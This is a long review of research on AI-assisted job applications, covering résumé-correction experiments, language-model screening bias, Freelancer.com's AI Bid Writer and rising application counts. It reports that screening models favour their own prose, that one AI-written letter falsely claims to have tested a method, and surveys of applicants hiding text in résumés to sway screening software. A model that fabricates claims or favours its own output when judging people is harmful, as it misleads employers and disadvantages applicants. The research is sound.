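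That last result assumes that AI narrows the gaps in quality between letters without changing their ranking, so it wouldn't hold for agents that write every letter from scratch and equally well.

### Correcting half a million résumés

The largest experiment gives the best evidence that help with writing can be harmless to employers. In *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires*, Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2025) studied 480,948 people who began to register on an online marketplace for freelance work during five weeks in the summer of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The researchers randomly gave half of them a tool that underlined mistakes in their profile, which served as a résumé, and suggested corrections. The tool also gave advice on wording and tone but couldn't write the profile for them.

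The analysis covers the 194,700 people who completed a profile and were approved by the platform. Those with the tool were 8% more likely to find work in their first weeks on the site (margin of error 3% to 13%). They didn't send more applications or ask for higher pay, so the difference seems to come from how employers reacted to the writing. In the published paper, Wiles and colleagues estimate that their wages were 10% higher. In an earlier draft, van Inwegen (Wiles's former name), Munyikwa and Horton (2023) estimated 8.4% and warned that the increase might reflect a change in who got hired.

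An applicant's profile might say "reconsiled leger acounts". An employer might take the mistakes as evidence of carelessness, in which case correcting them hides something useful. Or the mistakes might only make it harder to see that the applicant can reconcile ledger accounts, in which case correcting them reveals a skill. The researchers call these the signalling view and the clarity view. Both predict that better writing gets people hired, but only the signalling view predicts that employers will end up disappointed, because they relied on a false signal.

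The platform asked employers for a private rating at the end of each job. Workers who had used the tool averaged 8.84 out of 10, and the others 8.835. Van Inwegen and colleagues take this as support for the clarity view and offer a model of how it could work. In their model, a good résumé reveals how productive its writer is, but some people find writing one harder for reasons unrelated to their work. A tool that makes writing easier lets more people show what they can do, so employers hire more of them and aren't disappointed. In Spence's model, making writing easier in the same way would have destroyed information.

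The ratings are weaker evidence than they look. If the tool simply added hires, only about one in fourteen of its users' hires were extra. Even if those workers had been rated a full point lower than the others, the average would have fallen by only 0.07, which is within the margin of error. The researchers calculate that they had an 80% chance of noticing if the extra workers were worse by a fifth of a standard deviation, but that seems optimistic when those workers were such a small share of hires. They also acknowledge that employers may have been wrong to treat writing as a sign of ability, in which case correcting the writing mistakes would have removed a prejudice.

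Differences between the applicants may explain why the tool got freelancers hired when ChatGPT didn't get the Dutch students more interviews. Fewer than a fifth of the freelancers came from English-speaking countries, and Abbas Nejad and colleagues report an error rate of 8% in freelancers' profiles written without the tool, against 2.8% in the students' letters. The profiles were also about 70 words long and described experience, while the letters were about 430 words long and mostly had to convey motivation and personal qualities. There was more to fix in the profiles, and fixing it didn't require saying anything new about the person.

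The résumé experiment therefore supports proofreading, the mildest kind of help, and probably also help in stating real experience more plainly. It provides less evidence about an agent that tailors a cover letter to a job advertisement.

### When a language model reads the application

The experiments described so far used human readers. But an employer may have a language model sort the applications first, and language models appear to favor text written by language models.

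*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) used 2,245 real résumés written before AI tools became common. Several models wrote new opening summaries based on the rest of each résumé. Each model then compared its own summary with the human one and picked the stronger, without seeing the rest of the résumé or any job advertisement. Since both summaries described the same person, any consistent preference had to come from the writing.

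The larger models strongly preferred their own summaries to human-written ones. After adjusting for length, tone, vocabulary and other measurable features, Xu and colleagues put the bias at 67% to 82%. They calculated bias as how often a model picks its own version minus how often it picks the human one, so GPT-4o's 82% means choosing its own summary about 91 times in 100. Much smaller models showed little bias or none. The larger models also chose their own summaries in cases where human judges thought the human version was better, though only three people judged each type of comparison.

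To see how this might affect applicants, the researchers simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. In each round, a model chose four finalists from ten résumés, five real ones and the same five with summaries written by that model. The AI versions were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The gap was among the largest in accounting.

An accountant who tells her agent not to tailor her application could therefore lose out even if no employer takes a plain application as a sign of weakness. The screening model would rank her below an equally good applicant because of her prose, and no recruiter would see that the two were equally good.

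Part of this self-preference may be a general preference for AI-written prose. When Xu and colleagues had models compare their own summaries with another model's, the self-preference was weaker and inconsistent. DeepSeek-V3 still favoured its own summaries, by 12% over GPT-4o's and 15.5% over a Llama model's, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's to its own. None of these preferences was statistically significant when the researchers used human judgements to adjust for quality.

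Employers can reduce the bias fairly easily. Telling the model to ignore whether a human or an AI had written the text cut the bias from 82% to 61% in GPT-4o and from 79% to 30% in the Llama model. Having two small models vote alongside the large one worked better, cutting the bias to between 23% and 30% in all three large models that Xu and colleagues tested. An applicant's only remedy is to use AI herself, ideally the same model as the employer. Choosing an agent for that reason would be a form of tailoring that could improve her ranking without telling a human reader anything more about her.

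Later work confirms parts of this but finds smaller effects. In the Dutch study, ChatGPT also graded the students' letters and gave higher scores to the ones it had helped with, although it wasn't told which ones those were. Human recruiters also graded those letters somewhat higher, so bias toward its own output doesn't fully explain ChatGPT's scores.

A much larger follow-up, *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, November 2026), had eleven models write cover letters for 500 pairings of a real CV with a real job advertisement. Nine of the models then scored the applications from 1 to 10. When the scoring was based on the letter alone, the most favoured writer, Gemini 3.5 Flash, gained 0.45 points over the average, and the least favoured, a small model that runs on a laptop, lost 0.53. With the CV included, the largest advantage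 fell to 0.12 points, the strongest preference any model showed for its own letters was 0.22 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed practically no preference for its own.

These amounts are small compared with the 2.25 points by which the models, judging CVs alone, scored well-matched candidates above moderately matched ones. The choice of writing tool could still matter near the cut-off. In the worst combination, where all the stronger candidates used the small model and all the weaker ones used a favoured model, about two of every 25 strong candidates lost their place because of the difference in tools. Random variation in scoring displaced about two in 25 even when everyone used the same tool.

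Pagan and colleagues didn't include any letters written by humans, so their experiment can't measure how much an applicant loses by not using AI. They expect that gap to be larger than the one between AI tools, partly because of the earlier study. But in that study's main comparisons the models were given only a summary, and the follow-up suggests that preferences about style shrink a lot when a model is also given the facts. For an applicant with a strong CV who doesn't use AI, the 91-in-100 figure is probably far too pessimistic.

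The follow-up also measured which features the screening models favored. Similarity between the letter and the job advertisement mattered most, with nearly three times the weight of the next feature when the models were given only the letter. When they were also given the CV, the letter's similarity to the CV counted as much as its similarity to the advertisement. So AI screening rewards tailoring, including tailoring that stays close to the applicant's real record. But these features measure resemblance in wording and meaning, so an invented job that sounded like the rest of the CV might score well too.

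### Effects that a control group shares

All these experiments compare applicants with and without AI assistance who face the same employers at the same time. That is a good way to learn what AI does for one applicant, but it can't show what happens when nearly everyone uses AI and employers change how they hire, because such changes affect both groups.

A writing tool can help its users get hired just by moving jobs to them from other applicants. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs and a random half of them get the tool. If 52 of the jobs go to people with the tool and 48 to people without it, those with the tool are about 8% more likely to be hired, as in the résumé experiment. But employers have filled no extra jobs, and the advantage will disappear if everyone gets the tool. Van Inwegen and colleagues say they can't measure this crowding out, but they expect it to be small in their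 market, where newcomers compete with many established freelancers.

A change in how employers read applications would be even harder to detect. If a company stopped considering cover letters because so many came from agents, the letters would no longer help any applicant, with or without AI. An experiment run afterward would show that AI made no difference to anyone's chances, even though AI had caused the change.

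The closest thing to evidence of adaptation comes from *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, which asked evaluators how much they would pay to check a pitch, for example through a background investigation. The average rose from $37.27 to $39.37 when the writer could use ChatGPT. In a follow-up survey about hiring, people most often said they would turn to interviews. But nobody had to pay for a check or find time for more interviews, and the evaluators knew which pitches ChatGPT had helped with, whereas employers usually don't know which applicants used AI.

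Employers also learn over months or years from how their hires turn out. The recruiters in these experiments graded a handful of applications and never saw the applicants work. The freelance employers did see their hires work, but in 2021 they had little reason to suspect that software had improved a profile. Studying how employers respond once they suspect this requires records from a whole market, covering the time before and after AI-written applications became common.

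## Evidence from Freelancer.com before and after AI-written bids

Two teams of economists have used records of the whole market on Freelancer.com from before and after AI-written applications became common. Employers use the site to hire people for short remote jobs, such as repairing a web page or running an advertising campaign.

An employer on the site posts a job description and a budget. Workers bid by submitting a price and a short letter. The platform ranks bids mostly by each worker's reputation score, which it calculates from past jobs and reviews. The employer can open a private chat with any bidder, which counts as a callback here, and then hires one bidder or nobody. According to Galdin and Silbert, the average completed job in 2024 paid $334.

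Cui and colleagues studied internet marketing and PHP web programming jobs from January to September 2023. The average job attracted 51 bids. Before AI-written letters arrived on the site, about one bid in 170 led to an offer.

Bidding is free, but the platform limits how many bids a worker can make each month. Free members get six, according to its page *Fees and Charges*. Cui and colleagues report limits of 50 for members who pay $4.99 a month and 100 for those on the $8.95 Plus plan, and *The Best Freelancer Membership Plan for Your Needs* advertises 1,500 on the Premier plan. The accountant who wants 300 tailored applications in a month would need one of the more expensive plans.

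On 19 April 2023, the platform launched the AI Bid Writer without advance notice. With one click, a worker could generate a letter based on the job description and their profile, then edit it or send it as it was. Members on the Plus plan or above got it at no extra charge. Employers couldn't see who had the tool or which letters came from it.

Nearly two thirds of the workers with access tried the tool, and it wrote about 17% of all letters sent after the launch. About a quarter of those with access used it for more than 90% of their bids, while almost half used it for fewer than 10%.

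### Measuring tailoring by shared words

Cui and colleagues measured tailoring by comparing the words in a letter with the words in the job post. They gave each word in a text a weight:

weight = frequency in the text × log(*N* / (1 + *n*)).

Here *N* is the number of texts in the whole collection and *n* is the number that contain the word. The name of an unusual piece of software therefore counts for much more than a common word like "website". Each text is represented as a list of word weights, and the tailoring score is the cosine of the angle between the letter's list and the job post's. The score is 0 if the two texts share no weighted words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions.

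For example, one employer wanted a horizontally scrolling section on a WordPress site and required that it work on a demonstration site. A stock letter offering "top-notch experience" scored 0.001. A worker without the tool wrote two lines about the scrolling function, ended with "Plz chat now bro!" and scored 0.339. One of the tool's polished letters scored only slightly higher, at 0.354. The measure therefore reflects whether a letter is about the job much more than how well it reads.

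Another of the tool's letters scored 0.541, the highest of the four that Cui and colleagues print. It proposed a method that the employer had suggested in the post, then stated, "This method works on the demo site." The tool had only the post and the worker's profile, so it can't have tested the method. Unless the worker had tested it, the letter turned the employer's requirement into a false claim, much as applicants did when they claimed to know the imaginary Sontag connector. Neither team checked whether letters were true, so their results don't separate truthful tailoring from fabrication.

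Before the launch, when two people bid for the same job at the same price and with the same reputation, the one whose letter was a standard deviation more tailored was more likely to get the job, by about 17% of the average bidder's chance. A similar increase in reputation made more than three times as much difference.

### What the tool did for its users

To find out how access to the tool affected individual workers, Cui and colleagues compared the changes in results after the launch between 3,853 people who had access from the start and 14,395 who never did. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month earlier, which could have affected the two groups differently, so the researchers had to assume that any such effect had stabilized by the launch.

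Access to the AI writing tool raised the tailoring of cover letters by an average of 0.16 standard deviations, including the many letters that workers with access wrote without it. For letters written with the tool, the estimated increase was 1.31 standard deviations. Workers who had previously sent generic letters gained the most. Those whose earlier letters were one standard deviation more tailored than average gained only about half as much as the average worker, so the tool narrowed the differences between applicants.

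The benefit to users is much less certain. Access raised the chance of a callback by 5.2%, from a base of 7.4 callbacks per hundred bids, or roughly one extra callback for every 260 bids. The estimate is statistically significant, but it would not be if the two groups would have drifted apart after the launch without the tool, even by less than they had before it. They might well have, since workers with access made about nine times as many bids a week as the others and had better reputations. Cui and colleagues call the result suggestive.

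Most users barely edited the tool's letters. They sent more than three quarters of them within a minute of generating them, and only about one in twenty after five minutes or more. People whose own letters had been more tailored before the launch spent longer editing the tool's drafts.

When the same worker spent 3.2 minutes longer (one standard deviation) editing a draft, their chance of winning the job was 0.29 percentage points higher. This is a large difference, since letters written with the tool won only 0.44% of the time on average. But people probably put more effort into applications for jobs that suit them, and would have won more of those anyway.

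### Employers discounted every letter

Cui and colleagues compared the whole market before and after the launch to see whether employers also changed how they read letters. Before the launch, when a worker sent a letter one standard deviation more tailored than usual, the chance of a callback was about half a percentage point higher. After it, the difference was about a quarter of a point, a drop of 52%. The link between tailoring and job offers disappeared.

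Letters written without the tool lost value too. Their link with callbacks fell by 36%, compared with 70% for letters the tool had written. The larger fall for the tool's letters suggests that employers recognised some of them. The 36% fall is close to a direct measure of the externality, because workers who kept writing their own letters got about a third less benefit from the same effort once others could use the tool.

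Some of those people may have been using ChatGPT, however, so letters written without the platform's tool could still have been written with AI. There was also no market untouched by AI to compare this one with. The platform's policy of giving the tool to all its Plus members may explain only part of the decline in how much letters counted. In the longer records that Galdin and Silbert examined, letters began to count for less soon after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and for less still after the platform launched its own tool.

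Cui and colleagues found that the reward for tailoring had shrunk at every level of tailoring, including levels that were common before the launch. This counts against the explanation that AI had simply moved most letters up to a level where extra tailoring no longer helps. The drop appeared in the first month and lasted through the period they studied.

In Spence's model, employers learn from how their hires turn out. Most employers on Freelancer.com hire too rarely to do that, so they more likely noticed that the letters had changed. Employers who had hired someone on the site shortly before the launch cut the weight they gave to tailoring by about half, while other employers cut it by a little over a quarter. Knowing what letters used to look like seems to have helped employers notice the change.

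Employers turned to reputation instead. Its link with callbacks grew by 22%, though its link with who was hired didn't change. Because the reputation score also sets the order of the list, the same pattern would appear if employers read less of the list than before.

Across the market as a whole, the share of jobs in which an employer chatted with a worker, hired one and got the work completed did not visibly change, and neither did the prices workers asked or received. Cui and colleagues suggest that work histories made up for part of the information lost from cover letters.

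That is only partly reassuring, because totals would look the same if employers hired equally often but chose less suitable people. Even before the launch, tailoring explained less than 0.03% of the variation in callbacks once price, reputation and the worker's identity were taken into account. Such a small figure is unsurprising because callbacks are rare and hard to predict, but it means that the loss of the signal would have been hard to see in market-wide totals.

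### A letter worth $26

Galdin and Silbert studied coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250 over a longer period, from January 2021 to July 2024. Their records cover about 61,000 jobs and 2.7 million applications.

They used a language model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, to grade letters from 0 to 2 on each of nine questions. Five were about the particular job, such as whether the writer had read the details and understood how complex the task was. The other four were about general quality, such as clear English and relevant skills. The job-specific questions counted double, and a letter got no points for them if it was almost identical to another by the same worker. Scores ran from 0 to 18, and averaged 5.2 before ChatGPT and 11.9 for letters that the platform's tool wrote in 2024.

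Before ChatGPT, a letter that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26. That was a substantial advantage, since the average bid was $149 and workers took an average of only a minute and a half from opening the job post to sending a letter of about 90 words. By the spring and summer of 2024, the same improvement was worth only $15. Scores varied more by then, so employers' loss of interest wasn't caused by all letters looking alike.

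Employers had been paying for the job-specific part of the letter. When Galdin and Silbert separated the two groups of questions, they found no clear sign that employers valued general quality. In the résumé experiment, correcting mistakes did help freelancers find work, but a profile used for every job serves a different purpose from a letter about one job.

The records also suggest why employers cared about customisation. Before ChatGPT, letters that took longer to write were more customised, even among letters by the same person. Hired workers who had spent longer on their letters were also more likely to finish with a five-star rating. Employers couldn't see how long an applicant had spent reading the job post, but they could infer it from the letter.

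After AI writing spread, time spent on the application still predicted a five-star result almost as well as before, but the letter's score no longer did. So employers could no longer use the letter to identify careful workers, who were still more likely to do well.

Among letters from the platform's own tool, those that workers spent more time on even tended to have lower scores. Yet edited drafts won more jobs. Workers may have been replacing text that repeated the job post with something more useful to the employer, or they may just have spent longest on jobs they suited.

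### Simulating a market without letters

Records like these can't show the effect of the lost signal alone, because AI may also have changed the jobs employers posted and how fast people worked. Galdin and Silbert therefore modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT, then removed the letters from the model.

Workers in the model differ in ability and in cost, meaning the least they would accept for the job. Neither is in the records, so the economists inferred both from workers' behaviour. They first estimated how a worker's chance of being hired depended on her price and the time she spent on the letter. They then assumed that each worker had chosen the price and amount of time that were best for her.

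To see how this reveals cost, take a worker who bids $140 and has a 2% chance of being hired, and suppose that each extra dollar would lower her chance by 0.02 percentage points. Asking for one more dollar gains her two cents on average (a 2% chance of a dollar). It also loses her 0.02% of whatever profit she would make on the job. If $140 is her best price, the gain and the loss must be equal, so her profit must be $100 and her cost $40. In general,

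cost = price − (chance of being hired / fall in that chance per extra dollar).

Time spent on the letter reveals ability in a similar way. If one more minute would raise this worker's chance by 0.1 percentage points, it is worth ten cents to her. If she stops there, another minute must cost her about ten cents in effort. Galdin and Silbert assumed that *e* minutes of effort cost a worker of ability *a*

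*e*² / (2 × exp(*a*)),

so that abler people find writing easier, as in Spence's model. If two workers have the same prospects and one writes for four minutes where the other stops at two, the model counts the first as abler. Before doing this, the economists adjusted for the fact that some people get more done in a minute than others.

Finally, the economists estimated what employers believed and wanted. For each group of workers who looked similar on paper, they calculated the average ability of workers with each letter score, and assumed that employers knew these averages. From the hiring records, they then estimated that employers would pay $52 more for a worker whose ability was one standard deviation higher. Letter scores tracked ability fairly well, with a correlation of 0.55, whereas country, reputation and speed of reply together explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

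The simulation removes letters and changes nothing else. Workers compete on price, and employers judge them by what they can still see. Employers hire workers from the top fifth by ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. The table shows how the change depends on cost, where "low" and "high" mean the bottom and top fifths.

| Ability | Change in hiring, low-cost workers | Change in hiring, high-cost workers |
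|---|---|---|
| Top fifth | −15% | −24% |
| Bottom fifth | +14% | +39% |

The last figure looks large partly because employers already rarely hired those workers. The 24% drop is more serious because it affects able people who need higher pay, perhaps because they have good work elsewhere, and who had relied on their letters to justify it.

### Who bears the loss

The average winning price in the simulation falls by 5%, from about $108 to $103, and employers fill slightly fewer jobs. Workers as a group lose 4% of their surplus, which is what they gain from being hired after subtracting their costs and the effort of writing. Employers' surplus rises by less than 1%, and the combined surplus falls by 1%.

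Employers neither gain nor lose overall because they hire less able workers but pay them less. More able workers in this market tend to have somewhat higher costs, so when hiring depends more on price, more jobs go to the workers who can bid lowest, who are less able on average.

The total loss of 1% is what remains after large gains and losses among workers cancel out. In this simulation, most of the harm to others falls on strong rival applicants, and hardly any on the employers who read the letters.

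That result depends on workers naming their own price. If a council advertises an accountant's post at a fixed salary and can no longer recognise the best candidate, it pays the same salary for a weaker one. Employers in ordinary hiring could therefore bear more of the loss than employers on Freelancer.com, at least until they lower the salaries they offer.

The 1% also leaves out congestion, because the simulation doesn't change how many people apply or how many bids an employer reads. In the actual data, the average number of applications per job rose from 29 before ChatGPT to 63 after it. Galdin and Silbert estimated from clicks and chats that employers considered about 17 of them instead of 12, so the share considered fell. AI may not be the main cause of the increase in applications per job, since most of it came from more workers competing for fewer jobs. Applications per worker rose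 only from about 10 to 13, though the monthly limits may have kept that number down.

### Why the real market looked calmer than the simulation

Three differences between the studies may explain why one found no change in hiring or pay while the other predicts a marked shift towards weaker workers. The simulation removes letters altogether, whereas in the real market about half of the link between tailoring and callbacks remained after the launch. Real employers could also question bidders in a chat, while those in the simulation had no new source of information. Finally, Cui and colleagues followed the market for only five months after the launch.

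More importantly, they were looking at totals, where even the simulation predicts little change. In the simulation, the share of jobs filled falls from 40.9% to 40.2%, which would be easy to miss. The fall in pay should be more visible. Winning bids in Galdin and Silbert's records did average about 5% less after ChatGPT than before, but the mix of jobs and workers also changed, so this doesn't confirm the prediction.

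The 19% and 14% figures also depend on how well the model captures ability, since nobody tested these workers. If some people wrote longer letters because they had more free time, the simulated loss is partly a loss for people with free time rather than for more able workers. The link between time spent and five-star ratings is some evidence against this, though it comes only from people who got the job.

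So neither study shows directly that employers ended up with worse workers. The job completion rate after ChatGPT was 99% of the earlier rate. If quality did decline, it rarely declined enough to leave the work unfinished.

### Newcomers without reviews

The shift to reputation hurts newcomers, who were already at a disadvantage. Galdin and Silbert estimate that before ChatGPT, employers valued a worker with a high reputation about $87 more than one who had never had a job on the site, even when the two workers' letters made them seem equally able. A newcomer could close some of that gap with a good letter.

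The simulation predicts only small changes in hiring between groups with different reputations. But it assumes that employers still value reputation as they did before, and the 22% increase that Cui and colleagues found suggests that they don't. Neither study reports how AI changed newcomers' chances of being hired, but newcomers' share of applications for coding jobs rose from 13% before ChatGPT to 21% after it.

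The other way for new workers to get hired is to charge less. Cui (2025) used the site's records from 2018 in *Bidding for Reputation* to study how workers build up reviews. New workers bid low and raised their prices once they had good reviews. Employers would pay 22 to 24 percentage points more for someone with five good reviews than for someone with none, partly because the reviews were evidence of quality and partly because the worker had gained experience.

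Hiring a newcomer also helps other employers, who can read the resulting review. For a typical worker in Cui's model, 65% of the value of a first review goes to future employers and 35% to the worker. The hiring employer has no reason to consider those benefits, so newcomers get too few chances. Cui estimates that the best subsidy for hiring them, about 30%, would have raised the market's total surplus by 22%. The platform would have made more money by offering 20%. If easy tailoring makes employers even more reluctant to try unknown workers, the market also loses the information those trials would have produced. The simulation of a market without letters doesn't include that loss.

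Many newcomers don't bid low, even where it would help them get work. Wu's *Lower Prices, Lower Chances?* describes experiments on a large freelancing platform with novices from low- and middle-income countries. Low offers raised novices' callback rate by 54%, though only from 3.4% to a little over 5%. Yet 44% of the novices surveyed thought that a price below the budget would make them look like poor workers, and when researchers invited them to apply for a real job, only 5.5% of those who got no extra information bid that low. By Wu's estimate, a typical novice would need around 200 applications and $290 in fees to learn by trial and error that low bids help. An agent could therefore help a newcomer more by advising her on price than by polishing her letter.

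### From short contracts to ordinary jobs and agents

Ordinary employers also receive many letters and use them to decide whom to interview, so there is reason to expect them to react similarly. From the Dutch experiment, Abbas Nejad and colleagues concluded that AI makes conventional cover letters less informative too. It is harder to infer how large the effect would be for ordinary employers.

Freelancer.com shows employers ratings from previous clients, which are an unusually good substitute for cover letters. A graduate looking for a first job has nothing comparable. Cui and colleagues expect that losing the signal from letters could do more damage in markets without such a substitute, and they mention college admissions as another example.

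Hiring mistakes also cost less on the site. An employer who picks the wrong person for a $100 job loses $100 and perhaps a week. In the Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests hiring someone for the first tenth of a job to see how it goes. A freelancer can easily accept such a trial, but the accountant would have to leave her present job first.

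The letters were also slight. They took only 90 seconds to write, so their value as a signal was easy to destroy. A good conventional cover letter takes far longer and can include details the AI Bid Writer couldn't have known, which might have protected its value for a while in 2023. Those differences offer less protection against current models, particularly if an applicant gives her agent a full account of her career.

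The studies are least informative about the number of applications. The AI Bid Writer wrote letters, but a person still had to find each job, open it and click, and the monthly limit stopped most members from applying hundreds of times. An applicant's agent can do those steps itself, often on sites with no limit. Cui and colleagues think the limits may explain why applications did not surge after the launch. They warn that where applying is less restricted, AI could produce a much larger increase and overwhelm employers.

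## Surveys and platform counts of the rise in applications

The best-known count for ordinary jobs comes from LinkedIn. *AI sludge has entered the job search* (The Star, 2025), reprinted from the New York Times, reports that applications on the site had risen by more than 45% in a year, to an average of 11,000 a minute. That is about 16 million a day. The article names AI as one cause but doesn't estimate its share of the rise, and LinkedIn may have had more job seekers or more advertisements that year.

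LinkedIn's chief executive, Dan Shapero, has since given a figure that looks much smaller. Burleigh (2026), in *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications*, reports his estimate that job seekers send 30% more applications than before the pandemic. If both figures were totals for the whole site, and applications haven't fallen since 2025, LinkedIn must have had at least 10% fewer applications in 2024 than before the pandemic, which seems unlikely. Shapero may have meant applications per person, in which case much of LinkedIn's growth in applications came from more people applying through it.

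Companies that sell hiring software also count the applications passing through their systems. Workday (2026) released its latest report in October. Past the Bots, a company that sells résumé checks, gives the report's main figures in its post *69 Applicants per Filled Role (and the AI Application Flood)* (2026). HR Dive reports Employ's figures, and Walker (2026) reports Ashby's in *The job application got faster. The job search got worse*. Greenhouse's appear in the World Economic Forum's *In the age of AI, are human connections the new hiring advantage?* (2026). The last row of the table combines iCIMS's own page with BioSpectrum Jobs' *AI Is Reshaping Early Career Hiring Expectations, New ICIMS Data Reveals*.

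| Company | What it counts | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workday | Median applicants per filled role | 58 (2025) | 69 (2026) | +19% |
| Employ | Average applications per job | 207 (2024) | 258 (2025) | +24% |
| Ashby | Applications per hire | about 100 (early 2021) | about 291 | nearly three times |
| Greenhouse (UK, Ireland, Germany) | Applications per role | 2021 | 2026 | nearly three times |
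| iCIMS | Average applicants per opening | 33 (October 2025) | 31 (April 2026) | −6% |

*Past the Bots* doesn't give the number of employers or jobs behind Workday's median. Greenhouse handles 22 million applications a month, according to *The AI Hiring Doom Loop* (Bronsdon, 2026). iCIMS draws on more than 200 million applications and 5.5 million hires a year, according to *iCIMS December Report* (TechIntelPro, 2025). That is about 36 applications per hire, an eighth of Ashby's figure.

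With gaps this large, no single number describes how many applications employers receive. The companies serve different industries, and iCIMS found 65 applicants per opening in computing and mathematics, about twice its overall average. A few very popular advertisements also raise an average while hardly affecting a median. The founder of one New York start-up told The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry, that eight jobs had brought in 23,000 applications in 30 days. Changes in one company's figures over time are more informative than comparisons between companies, though such changes can also reflect a change in the company's customers.

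The burden can still be serious. Based on Ashby's figure, a recruiter who takes two minutes to read each application would spend nearly ten hours reading for each hire, up from a little over three hours in early 2021.

### A weak job market or AI?

The number of applications a job attracts depends on how many people are looking and how often each of them applies:

applications per job = (job seekers per job) × (applications per job seeker).

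AI mainly raises the number of applications each person sends. A weak job market raises the number of people chasing each job, and probably the number of applications each sends too, because worried people apply more widely. Workday's 19% rise could come from 19% more people chasing each job, without any effect from AI, or from the same people each applying 19% more often because of AI or the weak market.

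The job market has been weak. Burleigh reports that US job openings fell to 7.08 million in August 2026 and that monthly hiring was close to a ten-year low, excluding the pandemic. *Applicants 'ghosted' as AI floods job market* (Edmunds, 2026) reports that Neil Webster of the hiring-software company Employment Hero blamed AI for part of the flood of applications in New Zealand, but also pointed to the country's highest unemployment since 2015. British graduate jobs attract 140 applications each while employers expect to cut graduate hiring by 7%, according to HireVue's *Global Early Careers Benchmark 2026*.

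Employers using Workday received 173 million applications in the first half of 2024, 31% more than a year before, while openings grew by only 7%. In Fortune's *Job applications are up 31% this year as candidates struggle* (2024), Workday's head of personnel gave a similar explanation for this earlier jump, citing layoffs in some industries and fewer people leaving their jobs.

Evidence about individuals would be a better guide to AI's effect. Burleigh cites figures from Simplify, a job-search platform, whose users sent an average of 45 applications in May 2025, compared with a monthly average of 22 in 2024. The job market alone can't easily explain a doubling within about a year. But this compares one month, when many students are graduating, with the average for a whole year, and people who sign up to such a platform may apply more than most. In HireVue's Australian figures, graduate applications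 rose by 23% while employers' demand was stable, so falling demand doesn't explain the rise, though more graduates may have been looking.

Applications have also fallen while AI tools were spreading. In April 2026, iCIMS saw openings 15% above their March 2025 level while applications dropped by 10%. A year earlier, according to ChannelLife Australia, Workday had reported a shrinking pool of applicants while openings rose by 6%. The near-tripling that Ashby and Greenhouse report starts in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so some of it may be unrelated to language models.

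AI has probably added to the number of applications, since it removes most of the work of sending one, but none of these counts measures what percentage of the rise it caused. An employer who receives twice as many applications as in 2022 can't conclude that agents sent the additional ones.

### What applicants and employers report doing

Most applicants now use AI in some way. Past the Bots cites Workday's figure that 84% of job seekers do, and the World Economic Forum cites Greenhouse's finding that 78% of candidates in Britain, Ireland and Germany use it to tailor applications. The first figure may include people who only practised for an interview or asked for career advice. Neither figure measures how many applications an agent wrote from start to finish, or how many were truthful.

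Greenhouse also asked employers about dishonest applications. Kitson (2026), in *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications*, reports that 55% of the 500 respondents in Britain and Ireland had seen applicants claim skills they lacked, and 25% had seen text hidden in a résumé to influence screening software. These are shares of employers who had ever noticed these practices, so they don't show how common the practices are among applicants.

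In a 2025 Greenhouse survey, 41% of US job seekers admitted putting hidden text in their résumés, according to HRTechEdge, but only 22% of hiring managers had caught anyone doing so. If two in five applicants really hid instructions this way, an employer who checked 20 résumés would almost certainly find some. Perhaps few employers check, or many respondents thought the question was about ordinary keywords.

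Employers also use AI heavily. Burleigh cites a 2025 report by the consulting company Insight Global in which 99% of hiring managers said they used it in hiring, but that includes scheduling interviews as well as sorting applicants. AI increasingly conducts interviews too. Greenhouse's *AI interviews in hiring* reports that 63% of US job seekers have had an AI interview, based on a survey of 2,950 people in five countries. Kitson reports that 41% of employers in Britain and Ireland already use such interviews.

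Walker reports that only 21% of recruiters surveyed by Greenhouse were "very confident" that their screening systems weren't removing qualified people. The survey doesn't measure how many qualified people the systems remove, and it is fair to compare the systems with a tired recruiter who stops reading after the first fifty applications.

Karen Modesta Olsen, a professor at the Norwegian School of Economics, and two former students interviewed recruiters at large organisations and recruitment agencies. The recruiters gave cover letters very little weight and relied more on interviews, according to *The cover letter is obsolete in job applications* (Kragh, 2026). But Olsen notes that employers didn't always look at every application in the past, and AI now lets them do so. Her study is small, but unlike most of the evidence here, it doesn't come from a company selling hiring software.

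Greenhouse has a particularly clear interest in the results because it sells AI voice interviews. Its chief executive, Daniel Chait, responded to the 2026 employer survey by recommending an AI interview for every applicant. The answers may still be true, but Greenhouse has good reason to ask about a flood of applications and to publicise the most alarming replies. People who choose to answer a survey about hiring may also be unusually frustrated with the process.

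### Silence and jobs that do not exist

Applicants complain most about hearing nothing back. In Employment Hero's survey, 44% of New Zealand's workforce said an employer had cut off contact with them during a job search. Fortune (2026) reports on a survey in which about 51% of people who had finished an AI interview had heard nothing more or were still waiting, but notes that the survey included no comparison with human interviewers.

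Some of these complaints would be common in any competitive job market. The 81% in *81% Of Job Seekers Rejected Without Human Contact* (Michelle, 2026) is the share of US job seekers who were rejected at least once without speaking to an interviewer. But Chait estimates that only five in 100 applications reach an interview, so nearly everyone who applies for more than a few jobs should have had such a rejection, whether software or a person made the decision.

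Employers also waste applicants' time by advertising "ghost jobs", which they aren't actively trying to fill. Walker cites Greenhouse's internal estimate that 18–22% of advertisements in a typical quarter are ghost jobs. Some employers use them to build a list of future candidates or to look as if they are growing. Others change their plans after advertising. A restaurant that always needs waiters may leave an advertisement up permanently.

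Surveys produce much higher figures because they measure how many people have encountered ghost jobs, not what share of advertisements are ghost jobs. HRTechEdge reports that 69% of US job seekers have encountered a fake or misleading posting. This is compatible with a fifth of advertisements being ghost jobs, since someone who answered only five at random would then have a 67% chance of encountering at least one. Similarly, Fortune (2026) reports a 2024 survey in which 81% of recruiters said their employer posted ghost jobs, which is possible even if each employer posts only a few.

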